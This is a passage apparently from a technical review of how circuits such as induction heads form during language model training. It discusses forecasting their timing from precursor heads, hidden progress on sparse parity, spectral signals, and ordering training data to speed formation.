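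Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' results agree with Dong's on the direction of the size effect but not on its speed or severity. An 83-million-parameter model began to decline only after about 280 billion tokens, and the effect was small. They also checked for heads that attend to very few positions. The share of such heads rose during training in a 53-million-parameter model and fell in a 106-million-parameter one. Both models lost learning ability, so concentrated attention can't fully explain the loss. However, learning a language draws on many circuits and may not fail just because one of them can no longer form.

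## Forecasting a circuit from earlier checkpoints

In Dong's runs, validation loss kept falling while the models lost the ability to form an induction circuit, so only measurements inside the network could have given a warning. A forecast could concern when a circuit will form, whether it will form at all, or how dense its pattern must be in the training data. Most of the evidence concerns timing and comes mainly from models that did form the circuit, so a method that predicts the timing well may still not help identify models that will never form it.

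### Hidden progress in sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, a network makes progress long before its accuracy improves. Each input is a list of n random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them, which the network has to identify. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. As in Dong's odd-or-even task, a partly correct set predicts the label no better than a random guess.

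Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task. Accuracy typically stayed at chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Although this pattern resembles a blind search for the right bits, none of a million runs succeeded almost at once. Some should have if the search were blind, because a blind search has the same small chance of success at every step.

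Their explanation is that the gradient favours the relevant bits from the start. Take one hidden unit with weights w and output ReLU(w·x), and let the loss be minus the label times the output. Gradient descent then changes weight i at a rate proportional to the average of

label × xᵢ × (1 if w·x > 0, otherwise 0)

If bit i is relevant, multiplying the label by xᵢ cancels that bit, since xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a product of k − 1 bits; if it is irrelevant, the product grows to k + 1 bits. The unit's activity generally correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones, so the relevant weights get larger gradient updates. Barak and colleagues call this difference in correlation a Fourier gap, because writing a function of bits as a sum of such products is a form of Fourier analysis.

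For an invented case with k = 2 and equal starting weights, the pushes can be calculated exactly.

| Number of bits | Push on each relevant weight | Push on every other weight |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.123 | −0.014 |
| 101 | 0.040 | −0.0004 |

With 101 bits and batches of 64 examples, the random error in each push is about 0.09, so a single batch reveals almost nothing about which weights are relevant. Averaging over 100 batches reduces the error to about 0.009, which is small enough to distinguish the two relevant weights from the others. If the learning rate is small, accuracy is still at chance after those 100 batches.

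Barak and colleagues also proved that an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums, trained in very small steps, spends almost all the time before convergence on the plateau, with an error of at least 49% (guessing gives 50%). In wide two-layer networks with a polynomial activation, however, the error fell steadily from the beginning, with no plateau.

The learning time changed little when training was repeated from the same starting weights with different batches, but it varied widely between different starting weights. The starting weights therefore largely fix the learning time before training begins.

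A forecast also needs a rule that uses hidden progress to predict when the circuit will form. The progress measures for modular addition and the local learning coefficient both track changes inside a network, but neither provides one. The sparse parity experiments also don't settle the other two forecasts, because every example contained the pattern, so its density didn't vary.

### Dating an induction head from its precursor

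Dong proposes a dating rule for induction heads. The precursor, a component that forms before the full circuit, is the previous-token head. Its formation step is when the best such head puts half its attention on the previous token, and the induction head's is when the best prefix-matching score reaches 0.5. The rule is

induction step = 1.241 × previous-token step

Dong fitted the constant on five Pythia models, then tested it without changing it on six others, where the median error was 5%. OLMo 1B, which has a different architecture, tokeniser and training data, gave a ratio of 1.244.

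If the previous-token head forms at step 800, the rule predicts that the induction head will form at about step 993, which gives 193 steps of warning in a run of 143,000. A second method uses a single attention score at step 512, when the induction score is still at its baseline in every model. For an induction head that forms at step 993, this method would give 481 steps of warning. Its median error on the same six models was 12.8%.

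| Reading | Step of the reading | Notice | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token score reaches 0.5 | 800 | 193 steps | 50 steps |
| One attention score | 512 | 481 steps | 127 steps |

The earlier reading is less exact, but in both cases the error is about a quarter of the notice.

The test was easier than it sounds. Dong had set a maximum error of 25% in advance, and all six models met it. But if the rule is right, a forecast that the induction head would form at the same step as its precursor would be off by only 19%, so it would pass too. Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, so they were closely related to the models used to derive the constant. Dong did find that 200 randomly chosen heads predicted the step much less accurately, with an error of 42.5%. A more demanding test would compare the rule with a forecast of the same step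 for every Pythia model, since Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length largely set the emergence point, and the Pythia models share both.

The dates are also partly estimated, because Pythia's public checkpoints after step 512 come only at every thousandth step, as Baherwani and colleagues describe. Both events in the example would fall between steps 512 and 1,000, so the first method would give no advance warning to someone who had only the public checkpoints. Dong estimated such dates by interpolating between saved scores. With other cut-offs and a different interpolation method, the median errors were between 4.4% and 13%. A new run with frequent checkpoints would show how accurate the rule is.

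Dong derives the rule from a theory in which circuits form through rare random events. The theory gives the ratio as

e^(β(K − 1))

where K is the number of parts in the circuit and β is the cost of each part. For induction, with K = 2, the ratio of 1.241 implies β = 0.216. Dong compared this with a four-part circuit for identifying indirect objects, which completes "Ada and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to" with "Ada". The formula gives a ratio of 1.9, and the measured one was 2.1. This is encouraging, but Dong made the comparison after seeing the data. Other ways of measuring β gave values from 0.47 to about 1.0, and a β of 1.0 would put the four-part circuit 20 times later than its precursor. For a new circuit, then, someone would probably have to measure the ratio first.

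The theory also does not easily explain the forecast's accuracy. A wait for a rare random event is memoryless, meaning that the expected time left is the same however long the wait has lasted. If the last 193 steps in the example were a memoryless wait, the typical error would be about 12%, more than twice what Dong found. Dong suggests that runs that are fast at one stage tend to be fast at the next, and found a correlation of 0.89 between stages in networks trained from scratch. That would explain the accuracy, but it makes the process more regular than it is in the basic theory.

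In Dong's synthetic experiments, how predictable the timing was depended on the task, even for the same kind of network. On an easy version of one task, 60 runs took nearly the same time, with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. On the hardest versions, the waits for the circuit to form were close to memoryless, and no measurement taken during a memoryless wait can help predict when it will end.

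The rule doesn't forecast whether the induction head will form. In Dong's runs on plain text, the previous-token head kept growing while the induction circuit stayed absent, so relying on this precursor could have produced a false alarm. The same problem arises with a harder skill, inferring the meaning of labels from a few examples in the prompt, which Dong tracked in Pythia models. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learned this at around step 3,900, and the one with 160 million at around step 12,400, typically after about five times as many steps as their induction heads took to form. The 70-million-parameter model still hadn't learned it by the end of training, though a rule fitted to the larger models would have predicted a date for it.

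No one has shown that changing the precursor's strength changes when the circuit forms in these models. Dong tried four times, but the results were inconclusive because other heads could do the same job. The best causal evidence still comes from Olsson and colleagues, who altered the architecture to supply the previous token directly and found that in-context learning appeared earlier.

### Whether the timing is random

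Dong presents these forecasts as a direct counterexample to two other 2026 papers, though the three studies address different questions. Lavie and colleagues call the onset of copying in softmax attention "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities", and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that capabilities emerge at random points in training.

| Study | Event | What differs between the networks |
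|---|---|---|
| Lavie and colleagues | A head starts copying the previous token | Number of training examples |
| Baherwani and colleagues | The model answers one prompt correctly | Random seed and model size |
| Dong | An induction head forms after a previous-token head | Model size, training data and model family |

Lavie and colleagues compare networks that have each finished training on a different number of examples. Just below the critical number, the best solution still spreads attention evenly, with no sign that slightly more data would produce copying. With linear attention, however, theory predicts growing fluctuations before the first transition, which could serve as a warning. Neither result is about the order of events within one run. Dong also forecasts a different event, using the copying head as a precursor. The transition that Lavie and colleagues call unpredictable has already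 happened when Dong's first forecast begins.

Their theory also gives a formula for the critical number of examples at which that transition occurs, based on the sequence length, the vocabulary size and the scales of the weights and noise. The formula matched experiments across a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. "Unpredictable" here means that observing networks below the threshold doesn't reveal where the threshold is. The formula makes this one of the few cases where a researcher can calculate the required data before training, although only for a single attention layer on an artificial task.

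Baherwani and colleagues show that the date when the induction head forms varies between random seeds, but they didn't try to predict it from earlier measurements in the same run. A seed could delay the precursor and the induction head together, so the date would look random across runs but still be predictable within each one. The sparse-parity result shows how a date can be both random and determined in advance. Dong didn't test the rule on different seeds of the same model. Applying the frozen constant to the 50 Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined would be a much better test than Dong's six models.

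The studies disagree partly because they count different things as emergence. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) measured attention to the previous token across many seeds of the Pythia models. This attention typically began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, although the layer and head where it formed varied a lot. Aoyama and colleagues likewise found that the time when induction heads emerge differed only slightly across three seeds. Attention patterns thus seem to start forming at fairly consistent times, while the time when a model first gets a particular prompt right varies far more. A correct answer requires several heads to work well enough together, and it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to other answers.

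### Signals that need no known circuit

Dong's method requires knowing the precursor in advance, which is possible for induction because researchers have already worked out the circuit. A more general warning sign would be some property of the weights or activations that doesn't depend on the circuit.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, looked for one in the recent movement of the weights. Xu stacked about ten successive weight updates into a matrix and calculated its singular values, which measure how strongly the updates move in each of their main directions. Random-matrix theory supplies a natural candidate for a warning threshold. A direction with a singular value below

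ν(p(W − 1))^(1/4)

is indistinguishable from noise, where ν is the noise in each weight, p is the number of weights and W is the number of updates. If a new circuit began as a weak direction buried in noise, crossing this line might mark its start.

The test failed because every direction was always above the threshold, so the threshold couldn't mark a transition. Xu puts the threshold between 0.2 and 1.5, while the smallest singular values observed were between 12 and 80. With the paper's own example settings, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.000003, which is even further below the observed values.

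Xu then examined the ratios between neighbouring singular values, the largest of which marks the gap between the dominant directions and the rest. Changes in this gap preceded grokking in all 24 runs with weight decay, compared with 1 of 24 without it. This contrast suggests that the changes may carry some information about whether a network will grok, but predicting when it will grok would also require a rule for how long after the change grokking occurs. The gap can also be small. In a model with 124 million parameters, the largest ratio was only about 1.12.

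In the study of three billion-parameter models described earlier, Xu measured individual heads instead. The signal is the effective number of directions in which a head's output varies across 2,000 test sequences. This number is 1 if the output always lies along one direction, and 3 if it varies equally along three. For every induction head sampled from the finished models, the number was raised at or before the first checkpoint where the head passed the test for induction.

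"At or before" includes cases with no advance warning, and with ten checkpoints per model, the intervals between checkpoints are long. Some OLMoE heads already passed the test at the first public checkpoint, so the data can't show any advance warning for those heads. Xu also started from heads that did become induction heads. Using the signal as a forecast would require knowing how many other heads showed it but never became part of the circuit.

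### Choosing data to speed up a circuit

If researchers understand what a circuit learns from, they should be able to make it form earlier by changing the data. Chen, Luo and Pan did this for induction heads by using their method, mechanistic data attribution, to find the most influential examples and then duplicating them.

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of score to study when in training to choose examples. They ranked texts by their influence on the components that match a token to its earlier occurrence, once at a checkpoint where the circuit was still forming and once at a later one where it already worked. After 1.2 billion tokens, the model trained on texts chosen at the earlier checkpoint had 2.6% lower perplexity overall than the model trained on the later selection, and 1.3% lower perplexity on passages where a repeated word had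 previously been followed by different words. The examples that influence a finished circuit are therefore not necessarily the ones that build it fastest, which limits what researchers can learn about formation from a finished model.

The order of the data also mattered. In a model with 160 million parameters, Chen and colleagues varied only the order of a fixed set of texts. Starting with texts that exercise the whole circuit and then moving to texts that concentrate on matching worked better than interleaving the two kinds or reversing the order. Predictions improved on mathematics and code but not on web text.

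They then trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, placing 1.2 billion selected tokens at the start. This model reached the ordinary model's final validation performance after 82 billion tokens. Loss falls slowly that late in training, so using 18% fewer tokens can correspond to a small difference in loss. Still, the advantage lasted long after the model had finished training on the selected tokens.

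Both models trained on the same texts overall, so every pattern had the same density across the whole run but a different density near the start. A forecast based on the average mixture would not have predicted this effect, or the deadline that Dong found when repeated text arrived too late.

The previous-token step was usable early with either data order, but matching appeared sooner with the selected order. If data order can change the interval between the two, the ratio of 1.241 in Dong's dating rule probably holds only for runs with a roughly constant data mixture.

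These experiments changed the timing of circuit formation. The best interventional test of whether a circuit forms at all is Dong's switch from plain text to a mixture with enough repeated passages. The induction circuit formed after the switch in all ten runs and never formed without it. A researcher who has already measured the threshold can therefore reliably forecast that the circuit will form when the data is well above it.

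Dong measured separately how the wait depends on earlier training with plain text, on batch size and on the share of repeated text, then predicted the wait for three untried combinations of these factors. Two predictions were off by 8.4% and 1.3%, but the third, for the combination nearest the threshold, was off by 112%. Dong attributes this failure to parts of the circuit competing for the same capacity near the threshold, but that explanation has not been tested directly.

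The threshold density came from comparing many finished runs with different data mixtures. Neither the precursor rule nor the spectral signals give it, and no experiment described here has determined it from the early checkpoints of a single run.
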